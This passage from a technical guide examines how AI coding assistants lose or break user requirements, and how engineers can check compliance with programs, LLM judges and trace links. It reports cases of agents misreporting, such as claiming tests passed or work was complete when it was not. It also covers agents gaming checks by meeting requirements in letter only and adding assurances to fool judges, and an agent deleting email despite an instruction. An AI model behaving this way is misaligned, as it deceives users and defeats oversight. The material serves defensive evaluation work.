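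Starting a new session from the record restores what compaction lost and removes outdated text. It can also save tokens. If the old conversation contains 150,000 tokens, the model processes all of them at every call, while a new one might begin with 500 tokens of requirements and 20,000 tokens of code that the agent has to reread. The main drawback is the extra work for the engineer, who has to check the record, explain the state of the work and mention any approaches that have already failed, because the assistant may otherwise try them again.

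None of this is necessary in a short session, because the harness won't compact the conversation. Keeping the current requirements in the main instruction file takes the least effort for work that lasts several days. Starting a new session is worthwhile when the task changes, when the summary gets the goal wrong, or when the assistant keeps returning to a requirement the user has withdrawn.

### When the model can see the rule and still breaks it

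Pinning only ensures that a requirement is in the model's input. As the restatement experiments showed, a model can reproduce a requirement perfectly and still break it. The 12 models Huang and colleagues tested followed 72% to 86% of the rules in their input, and Wang's agent deleted email in 13 sessions right after being reminded not to.

Anthropic's Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message. The model tries to follow it, but nothing enforces it. Anthropic recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of the model's output. A hook is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before the agent uses a tool.

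After the incident, Yue's agent apologised and told her that it had saved her instruction to memory as a hard rule. That could help the instruction survive the next compaction, but the agent could still delete email unless it was denied permission to do so. For the import service, the engineer should keep R3 in the instruction file so that the assistant can plan around it, and rely on restricted database credentials to enforce it.

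## Checking answers against the record

A model can break a requirement that is plainly in its input, so each answer needs checking against the record. A program is the best checker for any requirement it can test. An LLM judge can help with the rest, but its objections need a second check, because if only 5% of answers break a requirement, more than two thirds of a fairly good judge's objections will be wrong. The assistant's own statement that it met a requirement is weak evidence. In one sample of real work reports by coding agents, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

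### A check for each requirement

A program can check the text of an answer, for example which modules the code imports, and a test can run the code to check its behavior. An LLM judge or a person has to decide the rest. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses programs to check formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and a judge to check meaning and business or legal rules.

That study's programs score compliance from 0 to 1 and count any score of at least 0.5 as a pass. This threshold would be dangerous in engineering, because under it the import service would meet R2 even if it let in half of the rows without a timestamp.

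The five requirements in force could have these checks:

| | Check | What no program can decide |
|---|---|---|
| R1: standard library only | Program: compare every import with the list of standard modules | Whether code copied from a third-party package into the project is allowed |
| R2: no rows without a timestamp | Test: import a file that mixes good rows with rows that lack a timestamp | Whether an empty or impossible timestamp counts as missing |
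| R3: no writes to the production database | Test: attempt a write with every set of credentials in use, which the database must refuse | Which servers count as production |
| R4: log in JSON | Program: parse every line of the log | Whether the entries help anyone diagnose a fault |
| R5: at most 256 MB of memory | Test: measure peak memory on a large file, including any helper processes | Which file is large enough to represent real use |

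The engineer has to answer most of the questions in the last column only once. For example, if an empty timestamp counts as missing, the test file for R2 can include one. A search for `audit_log` should run alongside these checks in case it reappears. None of the five requirements needs an LLM judge.

### How ContextCov turns rules into checks

Writing checks by hand takes time. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, presents a system that generates them from instruction files such as AGENTS.md:

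1. The system splits the file into small pieces and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" therefore applies only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites each piece as a rule that makes sense on its own.
3. The model sorts the rules into four groups: commands the agent may run, patterns in the code, the structure of the project, and design principles that call for judgement.
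4. For the first three groups, the model writes a short Python program. For the fourth, an LLM judge compares the code with the rule.

Developers can read, edit or disable the resulting checks. When a rule changes, the system regenerates only the checks for that rule, so they don't keep enforcing the old wording. The checks are programs that inspect commands and code but don't run the software, so they could enforce R1 but couldn't measure the memory peak for R5.

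Sharma first applied the system to instruction files from 723 popular repositories, where it produced 46,316 checks from 48,921 pieces of text. About 74% of these checks were programs, and the rest relied on the judge. In a later evaluation, the system produced 788 checks from 665 pieces, and only 93 (12%) needed the judge. These numbers don't give the share of rules covered, because one piece of text can contain several rules or none. All but one of the 34,374 programs in the first evaluation had valid syntax, but they could still test the wrong thing.

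The accuracy of the flags (the violations a check reports) is more informative. Of 384 flags labelled by hand, 82.8% were correct, so about one in six was a false alarm. This figure excludes violations the checks missed. Some false alarms are a deliberate trade-off, because ContextCov applies the strictest reading of an ambiguous rule. For example, "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere, even if the developer had only one folder in mind. Sharma argues that a developer can override a false alarm, whereas nobody notices a missed violation. This argument is good for a rule like R3 but weaker for a style preference.

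The later evaluation also tested how ContextCov affected agents, using 300 tasks from 12 repositories in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov. Sharma also tested agents that had only the instruction file and agents whose work was reviewed by an LLM critic. The better of these two groups reached 67.0% compliance, and the other reached 50.3%.

However, ContextCov's own checks produced these scores, so the agents that received its feedback were correcting their work against the same checks that graded it. If a check implemented a rule incorrectly, following the incorrect version counted as compliance. This alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 21 points, but the real improvement could be smaller. Sharma also generated instruction files for repositories that had none, and these may not reflect what the maintainers wanted.

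### When to run a check

A check can prevent harm only if it runs before the action. ContextCov places a small wrapper in front of programs such as `npm`. The wrapper reads each command and either passes it on or refuses it. An agent could bypass the wrapper by calling the program by its full path, and Sharma describes the system as protection against mistakes rather than attacks. The possibility of a bypass is another reason to enforce R3 with restricted database credentials.

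Quick checks should run after every edit. Comparing imports for R1 and searching for `audit_log` take a second or two, and a mistake is easier to fix before the assistant has built on it.

Slow tests, such as importing a large file to measure memory for R5, can wait until just before delivery. All the other checks should run again then, because a change made to meet one requirement can break another. Every check has to run on the exact version that the engineer will receive.

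A failed check should tell the model which requirement it broke, what the check found and where, and what to do instead if that is known. ContextCov's messages quote the rule, name the file and line, and often suggest a correction. For R5, the message could be:

> The service failed R5, which limits memory use to 256 MB. It peaked at 400 MB while importing the large test file. Read the file in smaller batches. R1 to R4 still apply.

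If the only feedback is "check failed", the model has to guess what went wrong. If several attempts fail, the engineer can restart from the compiled specification, as in ReBIND.

A check that is often wrong should produce a warning instead of blocking the agent. ContextCov handles its LLM judge's verdicts this way, and tests of such judges support that choice.

### How well judges assess single requirements

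Canaverde and colleagues tested four candidate judges for SEQUOR. They paired 500 requirements with 500 tasks and had two strong models write one answer that met each requirement and one that broke it. They chose GPT-oss-120B, which correctly labelled 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the compliant answers. GLM-4.7 did slightly better overall, but GPT-oss-120B was more efficient.

This was a fairly easy test. Models had been told to write the violations, so they were probably more obvious than accidental ones. The requirements also came from a pool limited to those on which several judges, including GPT-oss-120B, usually agreed. However, Canaverde and colleagues checked only some of the answers by hand, so a few of the "compliant" answers the judge rejected may really have broken the requirement.

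Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used violations that were much harder to detect in *CompliBench*. Their 318 simulated customer service conversations average 16.6 turns, and the judge has to decide for each turn which company rule applies and whether the agent broke it. They kept a type of violation only if another LLM judge had failed to notice it.

| Test | Judge | Compliant cases judged correctly | Violations recognised |
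|---|---|---|---|
| SEQUOR | GPT-oss-120B | 88% | 99% |
| SEQUOR | GLM-4.7 | 91% | 99% |
| CompliBench | GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% |
| CompliBench | Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% |

The CompliBench ranges cover three industries. Its figures for compliant turns are somewhat too low for present purposes, because a judge also had to name the right rule. At best, a judge got every turn right in only 57% of conversations. The researchers reviewed GPT-5's errors and found that it had invented conditions for compliant turns, such as exact wording that the rule didn't require, and had accepted violations that resembled the correct behaviour.

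In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 653 single requirements and asked judges to choose between "yes", "partial" and "no" for each. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time, but a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 85.0%, because 555 of the correct labels were "yes". The judges did recognise some violations, but they were worst at partial compliance, which they usually accepted as full compliance. This matters for requirements such as R2, where rejecting most of the faulty rows isn't enough.

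The verdicts also varied when the same judge assessed the same answer five times. They changed for 5% of the requirements with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (using reasoning) and for 35% with the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricEval* that two judges were 7 and 12 percentage points more accurate when they assessed one requirement at a time than when they assessed a whole checklist at once. Asking the judges to reason first helped by a similar amount. Assessing five requirements separately takes five calls to the judge instead of one.

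Pan and colleagues also tested GPT-oss-120B. Its average accuracy on compliant and non-compliant answers was 89.6% on easy cases and 75.9% on hard ones, compared with 93.6% in SEQUOR's test. The reference labels came mostly from agreement between models, and people agreed with only 85% of the labels in a sample, so some of GPT-oss-120B's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

Judges are more dependable when the question is narrow. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that judges agreed strongly with human labels on questions such as whether an agent had read a certain file, but not on whether it had followed its instructions throughout a long log. To check for breaches of R3, an engineer should therefore ask the judge whether any command in the log wrote to a named server, not whether the assistant "respected the database rule".

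The choice of judge also affects scores. Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same ComplexIF answers and found that switching judges moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of individual requirements, but since about 90% passed, much of this agreement could be chance. An engineer who tracks compliance from month to month should keep the same judge, because a change of judge could look like an improvement in the assistant.

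### What a flag is worth

A judge that rejects 12% of compliant answers may seem good enough. But when most answers comply, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Let v be the share of answers that break the requirement, s the share of violations that the judge recognises, and c the share of compliant answers that it recognises. Then:

share of answers flagged = v × s + (1 − v) × (1 − c)

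share of flags that are right = (v × s) / (share of answers flagged)

SEQUOR's judge flags 98.8% of answers that violate a requirement and 11.7% of answers that comply. If 5% of answers contain violations, then in 1,000 answers the judge would flag about 49 of the 50 violations and 111 of the 950 compliant answers. Only about 31% of those 160 flags would be correct.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how often the assistant breaks the requirement. At a violation rate of 30%, 78% of the flags would be right, but at 1%, only 8% would be. A trial like the one with thirty conversations gives a rough idea of the violation rate. GLM-4.7 would not help much, since only 37% of its flags would be right at a violation rate of 5%.

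In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), an automated verifier flagged 37 of 200 answers for not following instructions, but a manual audit of a sample found no clear violations. Conventional checkers also raise false alarms when violations are rare. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) read all 31 flags that a set of code checkers had raised on work by four coding agents and found that every one was a false alarm.

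A flag that looks wrong is still worth checking carefully. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that look for factual errors, people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found a different, real error in 22 of the answers. The other three weren't clearly false alarms either.

The judge's approvals are much more useful than its flags. In the example, the 839 answers it passes would include, on average, fewer than one that breaks the requirement. A person could therefore read only the 161 flagged answers instead of all 1,000, which at two minutes each would take about five and a half hours instead of 33. On harder cases, the judge would also miss violations, so the engineer can rely on it as a filter only after testing it on similar requirements.

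A second judge can reduce the work further by rechecking the flagged answers. In the table, both judges are assumed to have the same error rates.

| For 1,000 answers, 50 of which break the requirement | Calls to a judge | Answers left for a person | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1,000 | 161 | 31% |
| Second judge, errors independent of the first | 1,161 | 62 | 79% |
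| Second judge, repeats half of the false alarms | 1,161 | 104 | 47% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the middle one, because judges tend to struggle with the same ambiguous cases. In Pan and colleagues' tests, four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, and the best single judge was right 79.9% of the time. Sending disagreements to a person is better than adding more judges and taking a vote.

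Even so, a judge is not suitable as the only check on R3. A person's time is better spent checking R3 than checking the log format.

### The assistant's own compliance table

Coding assistants often end their work with a table that lists every requirement with a tick beside it. The table takes the user no effort, but it only records the assistant's claim that it met the requirements. In Kruthof's experiment, a judge found that some constraints had been stretched or violated, and such checklists marked almost all of them as met.

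In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the logs of the work. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support, though most of the statements in those reports may still have been accurate.

In a separate set of cases where the agent later admitted the error, 69% of the claims overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database's missing tables, but its code discarded every instruction that would have created them. The agent did change the code, and only the user's test revealed that the change had no effect.

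Other studies show how such claims go wrong:

- **Incomplete work:** In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended with a report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.
- **Ignored failures:** *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 cases in which an agent submitted work that failed. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output had already named a test that later failed in grading.
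- **Tests of the wrong thing:** In Dhuri's study, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported in 11 of 36 steps that the task was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests did. Its own tests really had passed. It had added a requirement that the task didn't ask for, and its tests shared that misreading. The 11 steps came from only four projects, so they don't give a general error rate.

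An assistant's admission that work is incomplete or has failed is more credible than its claim that the work is complete. In *AgentSWE* (2026), nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. An engineer should therefore take "R5 not met" seriously and treat "R5 met" as unconfirmed.

A compliance table is more useful if each row names the command that tested the requirement, its output and the version of the code. The engineer's own script can then rerun the commands. The version matters because four of AgentSWE's nine unsupported reports contained assurances about code that had never been run in its final form.

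A separate model can also compare the report with the log. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector for this with GPT-6 Astra. It scored 93% on 419 reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored when asked a simple question. The measure gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. Comparing the report with the log can show whether the assistant ran the memory test, but not whether the test was good.

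### Meeting a requirement in letter only

An answer can pass a check without giving the user what they wanted. For the import service, the assistant could:

- copy a third-party package's code into the project, so that no forbidden import appears (R1);
- give every row without a timestamp the current time, so that no row lacks one (R2);
- wrap each old plain-text log message in a single JSON field (R4);
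- move the work to a helper process that the memory test doesn't measure (R5).

If an assistant is told only that a check has failed, the easiest change that makes it pass may not be the one the engineer had in mind, so the assistant can get around the check without intending to cheat.

Models can satisfy LLM judges in the same way. In Sharma's experiment, the agents with an LLM critic satisfied their critic best but solved the fewest tasks. Yang, He and colleagues also cite a model trained to simulate software environments that learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from a judge rose, but its accuracy didn't. The engineer should therefore remove the assistant's assessment of its own work from anything a judge reads.

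For each program or test, it helps to identify the laziest way to pass and rule it out. The test for R2 should confirm that good rows arrive with their original timestamps and that faulty ones don't arrive at all. The log check can require separate fields for the time, the severity and the message, if the engineer confirms that this is what R4 means. The engineer should keep the checks where the assistant can't edit them, and read any change it proposes to a test as carefully as a change to the service.

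## Linking requirements to code and tests

An assistant can meet the newest requirement but break code that met an older one. Trace links can limit this by showing which code and tests belong to each requirement. In one experiment, an agent that received such links passed 89% of the tests for earlier requirements, compared with 57% without them, but a different model did no better with them. Links from requirements to tests take little effort to maintain and are probably the most useful kind. Links to code are hard to reconstruct after the work is done. The most thorough method in a study from November 2026 found 81% of them, but more than four in five of its suggestions were wrong.

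### How new work breaks old work

*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* found that losses of earlier behaviour remained substantial even among tasks that a model had solved completely at turn 1. They came mostly in the early turns and after requests to handle errors or accept more kinds of input. Both kinds of request often mean rewriting code that already works. For example, if the engineer asks for the import service to accept a second date format, the assistant has to edit the row parser, which also enforces R2.

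*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on longer projects. The benchmark has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in total, and the agent keeps the same files and conversation throughout a task. After each round, automated tests check the new requirement and every earlier one still in force. If any test fails, the task ends and the remaining rounds score zero. Each agent had four attempts, and a round counted as passed if at least one attempt passed it.

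Agents passed 46.7% of first rounds, 21.3% of fifth rounds and 7.7% of tenth rounds. An agent can pass round 10 only after passing the nine rounds before it, so the rate would fall even if every round were equally hard. Fewer tasks have ten rounds, and those tasks may differ from the rest, which could also affect the rate.

Shen and colleagues also let agents start each round from a correct reference version of the project, for comparison. Twelve of the 13 agents then scored 22 to 40 points higher. Claude Opus 4.7, the best in the continuous test, rose from 54.0% to 76.7%. The researchers attribute much of this gap to the state of the agents' own code, but part of it comes from the scoring. An agent with a steady 75% chance of passing each round would earn only 31% of the credit for a nine-round task in a single attempt, even if its own code were as easy to extend as the reference version.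 Four attempts would raise that score, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the agents' code.

In every group of agents tested in EvoCode-Bench, 87% to 90% of failures were requirements that the agent hadn't implemented, rather than regressions. Among the strongest agents, regressions made up 18% of failures in later rounds, partly because only these agents got far enough to have much working code to break. Links that protect old behaviour would therefore prevent only a minority of the failures, but some of the others might be prevented by links that help an agent find where a new requirement belongs.

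Agents earned about 50% of the credit on tasks where project documents recorded the lasting requirements, and about 21% on the rest. The first group had only four tasks, so the difference could be due to the tasks themselves, but it fits the earlier advice to keep requirements in a file.

Newer models have more trouble connecting new features to old ones than preserving the old ones. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models build 32 web applications, each through ten requests. Eight of the models, including Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.58 out of 1 on earlier features, 0.55 on new ones and 0.51 on tests that combined the two. All eight did worst on the combined tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, often gave each page its own copy of the data, so items added on one page never appeared on pages built later. Among the last three requests, accuracy was also lower for requests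 that relied on more earlier features.

Some requirements have no single place in the code. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) gave agents 100 tasks in building server software. They kept the required interface the same and added structural constraints, such as a particular architecture, database or way of accessing the database. The share of tests that capable agents passed fell by roughly 30 percentage points. In the import service, R1 is such a requirement, because an import in any file can break it. Linking R1 to particular files would help little, which is another reason to run its check after every edit.

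### Tracing the new memory limit

This matrix shows the import service just before turn 22, when the engineer lowers the memory limit. "Needs" means the code exists because of that row, and "limits" means the row restricts how the code may work.

| | File reader | Row parser | Connection settings | Logging code | `audit_log` | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: import sensor data | needs | needs | needs | | | import a correct file |
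| R1: standard library only | limits | limits | limits | limits | limits | compare imports with the standard modules |
| R2: no rows without a timestamp | | limits | | | | import a small file in which one row has no timestamp |
| R3: no writes to production | | | limits | | | |
| R4: log in JSON | | | | needs | limits | parse every line of the log |
| R5: at most 512 MB | limits | | | | | measure peak memory, fail above 512 MB |
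| R6: `audit_log` function | | | | | needs | call `audit_log` |

The first row is necessary because most requirements in a conversation only restrict the work. Without that row, the file reader would look like code that nobody asked for. The two labels also matter when the engineer withdraws R6 at turn 26. The `audit_log` column then still contains "limits" twice but no longer contains "needs", so the function has no reason to exist. R3's test cell is empty, and the engineer should fill it first.

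Engineers call it impact analysis when they work out what a change could affect. For R5, it takes four steps:

1. **Follow the row.** R5 leads to the file reader and the memory test. The engineer first changes the test's limit to 256 MB and runs it on the existing code. If the service peaks at 400 MB, the test should now fail, which confirms that it can detect a breach.
2. **Follow the column.** R1 also limits the file reader, so the assistant can't solve the problem with a third-party package.
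3. **Look for code that depends on the file reader.** The matrix doesn't show this, but the code does. The row parser receives its rows from the file reader. If the assistant starts reading files in batches, a batch could end in the middle of a row, and the parser might reject a good row because its timestamp is in the other half.
4. **Choose the tests.** The engineer needs the tests for the task, R1, R2 and R5. The small file in the R2 test would fit into a single batch, so it needs a larger companion in which some rows cross from one batch to the next.

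The engineer can pass the result on with the request:

> The memory limit is now 256 MB instead of 512 MB. This mainly affects the file reader, which the row parser depends on. The parser must still accept every good row and reject every row without a timestamp. The code must use only the standard library. All other requirements still apply.

After the change, the engineer records turn 22 as the source of the new limit and runs the remaining tests before delivery. The fourth step is the most valuable here because running every test would not have revealed the broken rows. The R2 test was written for a service that read the whole file at once.

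### How RepoTrace supplies the links

Liu and colleagues built RepoTrace to do much of this automatically. It adds three steps before the agent starts each round:

1. A program scans the project for files, function names, imports and calls, and maps which files use which. It also notes what has changed since the previous round.
2. A language model reads the new request with this map and the records of earlier requests. It lists the files and functions that the request probably concerns, the behaviour it demands and any earlier work it might affect.
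3. RepoTrace adds a message to the request. It contains the earlier requirements with their files, the files that probably need changes, the files that depend on them, and an instruction to build and test the project afterwards.

In one EvoCode-Bench task, the agent develops a command-line tool over nine rounds. Round 6 adds a `schedule` command and round 7 adds a `critical` command. Without RepoTrace, the agent edited the shared code that starts each command and left out the call that ran `schedule`. With RepoTrace, the message linked both commands to the same file, and the agent added `critical` without disturbing `schedule`.

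The table shows the share of EvoCode-Bench rounds that agents passed. The first four rows are from the Terminus-2 harness.

| Model | Without RepoTrace | With RepoTrace | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.1% | 36.4% | −28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.2% | 36.2% | +79% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23.4% | 28.3% | +99% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.9% | 11.4% | +21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 44.7% | 54.9% | −20% |

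For the first row, the paper also reports that the average over the first ten rounds rose from 0.163 to 0.371. The gain in Claude Code was smaller, and the number of tasks whose final version passed every test rose only from 11 to 12 out of 26. DeepSeek passed more rounds in plain Claude Code than in Terminus-2 with RepoTrace, so changing the harness helped it more than adding RepoTrace did.

The abstract reports a 56.78% reduction in regression errors for DeepSeek in Terminus-2. This figure is the relative increase in the share of earlier rounds' tests that the agent passed, which rose from 57.06% to 89.46%. The share it failed fell from about 43% to 11%, a reduction of roughly 75%, so the abstract understates the improvement.

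It is less clear that the links caused the improvement. In Terminus-2, RepoTrace was already ahead in round 1, when there were no earlier requirements to trace. Some of the benefit may come from the project overview or the instruction to test everything, and Liu and colleagues did not test these parts separately.

The paper's explanation of why agents fail also needs more support. In failed rounds, 55% of the source files that agents changed were not changed in the reference solution. But a correct solution can change different files from the reference, and the paper gives no comparable figure for successful rounds.

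RepoTrace's records also don't show whether the agent met a requirement. RepoTrace saves each record before the agent starts work, so the record contains only a prediction of which files the request concerns. The message nevertheless lists earlier requirements under the heading "already-implemented rounds". If the agent failed to implement one, it would receive false information in every later round. An engineer who builds something similar should add the latest test result to each entry and call a requirement implemented only if its test passed.

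### TraceDev: links as a check for missing parts

*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links requirements to code while agents build a program from scratch. The agents start from a use case, a step-by-step description of how someone uses a system. Separate agents clarify the use case, design the program, write the code and test it. A fifth agent, the validator, links each step of the use case to a part of the design, and each part of the design to the code. When it finds a gap, it sends the design or code back for correction, up to three times.

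With Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceDev passed 53.6% of the tests for a tourism system. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two other systems of cooperating agents, passed 23.4% and 18.7%. This comparison doesn't show what the links contributed, because the systems differ in many other ways.

In tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, Chen and colleagues also removed one agent at a time. Without the validator, the share of required behaviour that an LLM judge found in the code fell from 54.8% to 39.9%. Without the tester, the share of tests passed fell from 47.2% to 13.9%. The links seem to help agents notice missing behaviour, but running the code does much more to make the code work.

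TraceDev doesn't link requirements to tests, so it can't show when a requirement, like R3, has code but no test. It also requires use cases in a fixed format, so an engineer would first have to rewrite the requirements scattered through a conversation as use cases in that format. The experiments don't cover later changes to the requirements.

### Recovering links after the work is done

Many projects have no links between requirements and code, so researchers have built tools that compare the two and suggest links. Researchers measure the accuracy of these tools by recall, the share of true links that a tool finds, and precision, the share of its suggestions that are correct.

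Older tools first search for code whose wording resembles the requirement, then ask a language model about each match. They miss code that uses different words. In one use case from the tourism system, a tourist leaves feedback about a site. Six files implement it, but these tools find only the two whose wording is close to the description. R5 would pose a similar problem, because the code for a file reader that keeps memory use low may not contain the word "memory".

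In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) instead gave GPT-5 all of a project's code at once. They tested a single agent, an agent with a critic that reviewed its suggestions, and two agents that argued for and against each link before a third decided. Precision and recall are averages over three Java projects. The last two columns are for the tourism system, which has 58 use cases and 308 true links.

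| Method | Precision | Recall | Links suggested | Correct links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then GPT-5 | 43.6% | 42.3% | 314 | 169 |
| Single agent, cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% | 336 | 188 |
| Single agent, told to find as many as possible | 17.8% | 80.9% | 1,141 | 269 |
| Agent with a critic | 26.9% | 66.5% | 659 | 239 |
| Debate, cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% | 457 | 217 |
| Debate, told to find as many as possible | 24.5% | 71.0% | 797 | 257 |

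The paper recommends the last method as the best balance between finding links and saving reviewers' time. For the tourism system, it found 40 more correct links than the cautious debate, but a person would have to review another 340 suggestions. At one minute each, that would take more than five and a half hours, which may be worthwhile for a medical device but hardly for an internal tool.

The results also vary between projects. In two of the three, the requirements are written as use cases. The third, a drone control system, has single "shall" statements, which are closer to what a user writes in a chat. The most thorough method found only 70% of the links in that project, and the cautious single agent found 26%.

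Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *R2Code*, report much better figures, 75.6% precision and 70.5% recall, on a medical records system. These scores aren't comparable with those of Banerjee and colleagues, who used a dataset of the same name but with 286 true links instead of 1,156. Wang and Mao's tool splits each requirement into its purpose, actions, conditions and results, and compares each part with the matching part of the code. It then writes a justification for the link and checks that against the requirement.

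R2Code's cost figures contain an error. The cost table lists 1,156 correct links, which would be a recall of 100%. At the reported recall of 70.5%, R2Code would have found about 815, so each correct link cost about $0.35 rather than $0.25.

These links are easier to get from a conversation. The harness can log which files the assistant changed at each turn, and the requirements record shows what the user asked for at that turn. Matching the two gives a list of probable links without any search. Some will be false, because agents also edit files unrelated to the request, but the log is still a better source than the assistant's own report of its work.

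### Whether links are worth the effort

The clearest evidence that trace links help comes from people rather than agents. In *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) gave 71 participants maintenance tasks on two existing systems, with trace links for half of the tasks. With links, participants worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. However, they sketched their solutions on paper, and the time saved doesn't account for the work of creating and updating the links.

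An agent may benefit less than a human developer from links between requirements and code, because it can search a whole project in seconds. RepoTrace's results suggest that some agents still benefit from knowing which earlier requirement a file serves. No experiment has compared how agents work with correct links, wrong links and no links, so nobody knows how much the accuracy of the links matters.

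For a project like the import service, the matrix has seven rows, and updating it takes a minute or two when a requirement changes. Each requirement should link to a test. Links to code are worth adding for requirements that concern a particular part of the program, such as R5, or that would be dangerous to break, such as R3.

If all the tests run within a few minutes, the engineer can run them all instead of using impact analysis to choose between them. Impact analysis is still useful for telling the assistant where to work and for finding tests that a change has made too weak, as with the small file for R2. In a project with hundreds of requirements, it also saves testing time, but a person can no longer maintain the matrix by hand. The engineer could then rely on the harness's log for most links and personally confirm only those for critical requirements.

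### What wrong and outdated links do

If a test or a piece of code isn't linked to its requirement, it may stay the same when the requirement changes. If nobody had linked the memory test to R5, the test would still allow 512 MB after turn 22, and a version that peaked at 400 MB would pass.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a false link can cause unnecessary edits. A false link can also hide an unmet requirement. TraceDev links the design to the code by looking for matching definitions and calls, so a function with the right name gets a link even if it behaves incorrectly. The requirement then looks implemented, and the validator is unlikely to send the code back.

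An empty list of affected code can be just as misleading. In the command-line tool described above, RepoTrace's message for round 7 reported 13 source files with no dependencies between them, and therefore nothing that the change could affect. The scan had missed the dependencies, since the file that starts each command calls the code for `schedule`. The agent kept `schedule` working anyway, possibly because the same message listed it as an earlier requirement. In such cases, a tool should report "no dependencies found", and the engineer should still run the other tests.

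In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 projects and estimated that only 2.2% were wrong. When moving code made a mention outdated, developers fixed the mention in 61% of cases, usually in the same set of changes.

Rules about which parts of the code could use other parts were less reliable. The code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. Trace links probably behave similarly. A program can check after every edit that a linked file still exists, but a test is needed to show that the file still meets the requirement.

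Outdated tests are the most dangerous, because an assistant may act on them. When the engineer withdraws R6 at turn 26, its row in the matrix lists the `audit_log` function and the test that calls it, and both must be removed. If the assistant removes only the function, the test will fail, and an assistant told to fix every failing test may put `audit_log` back.
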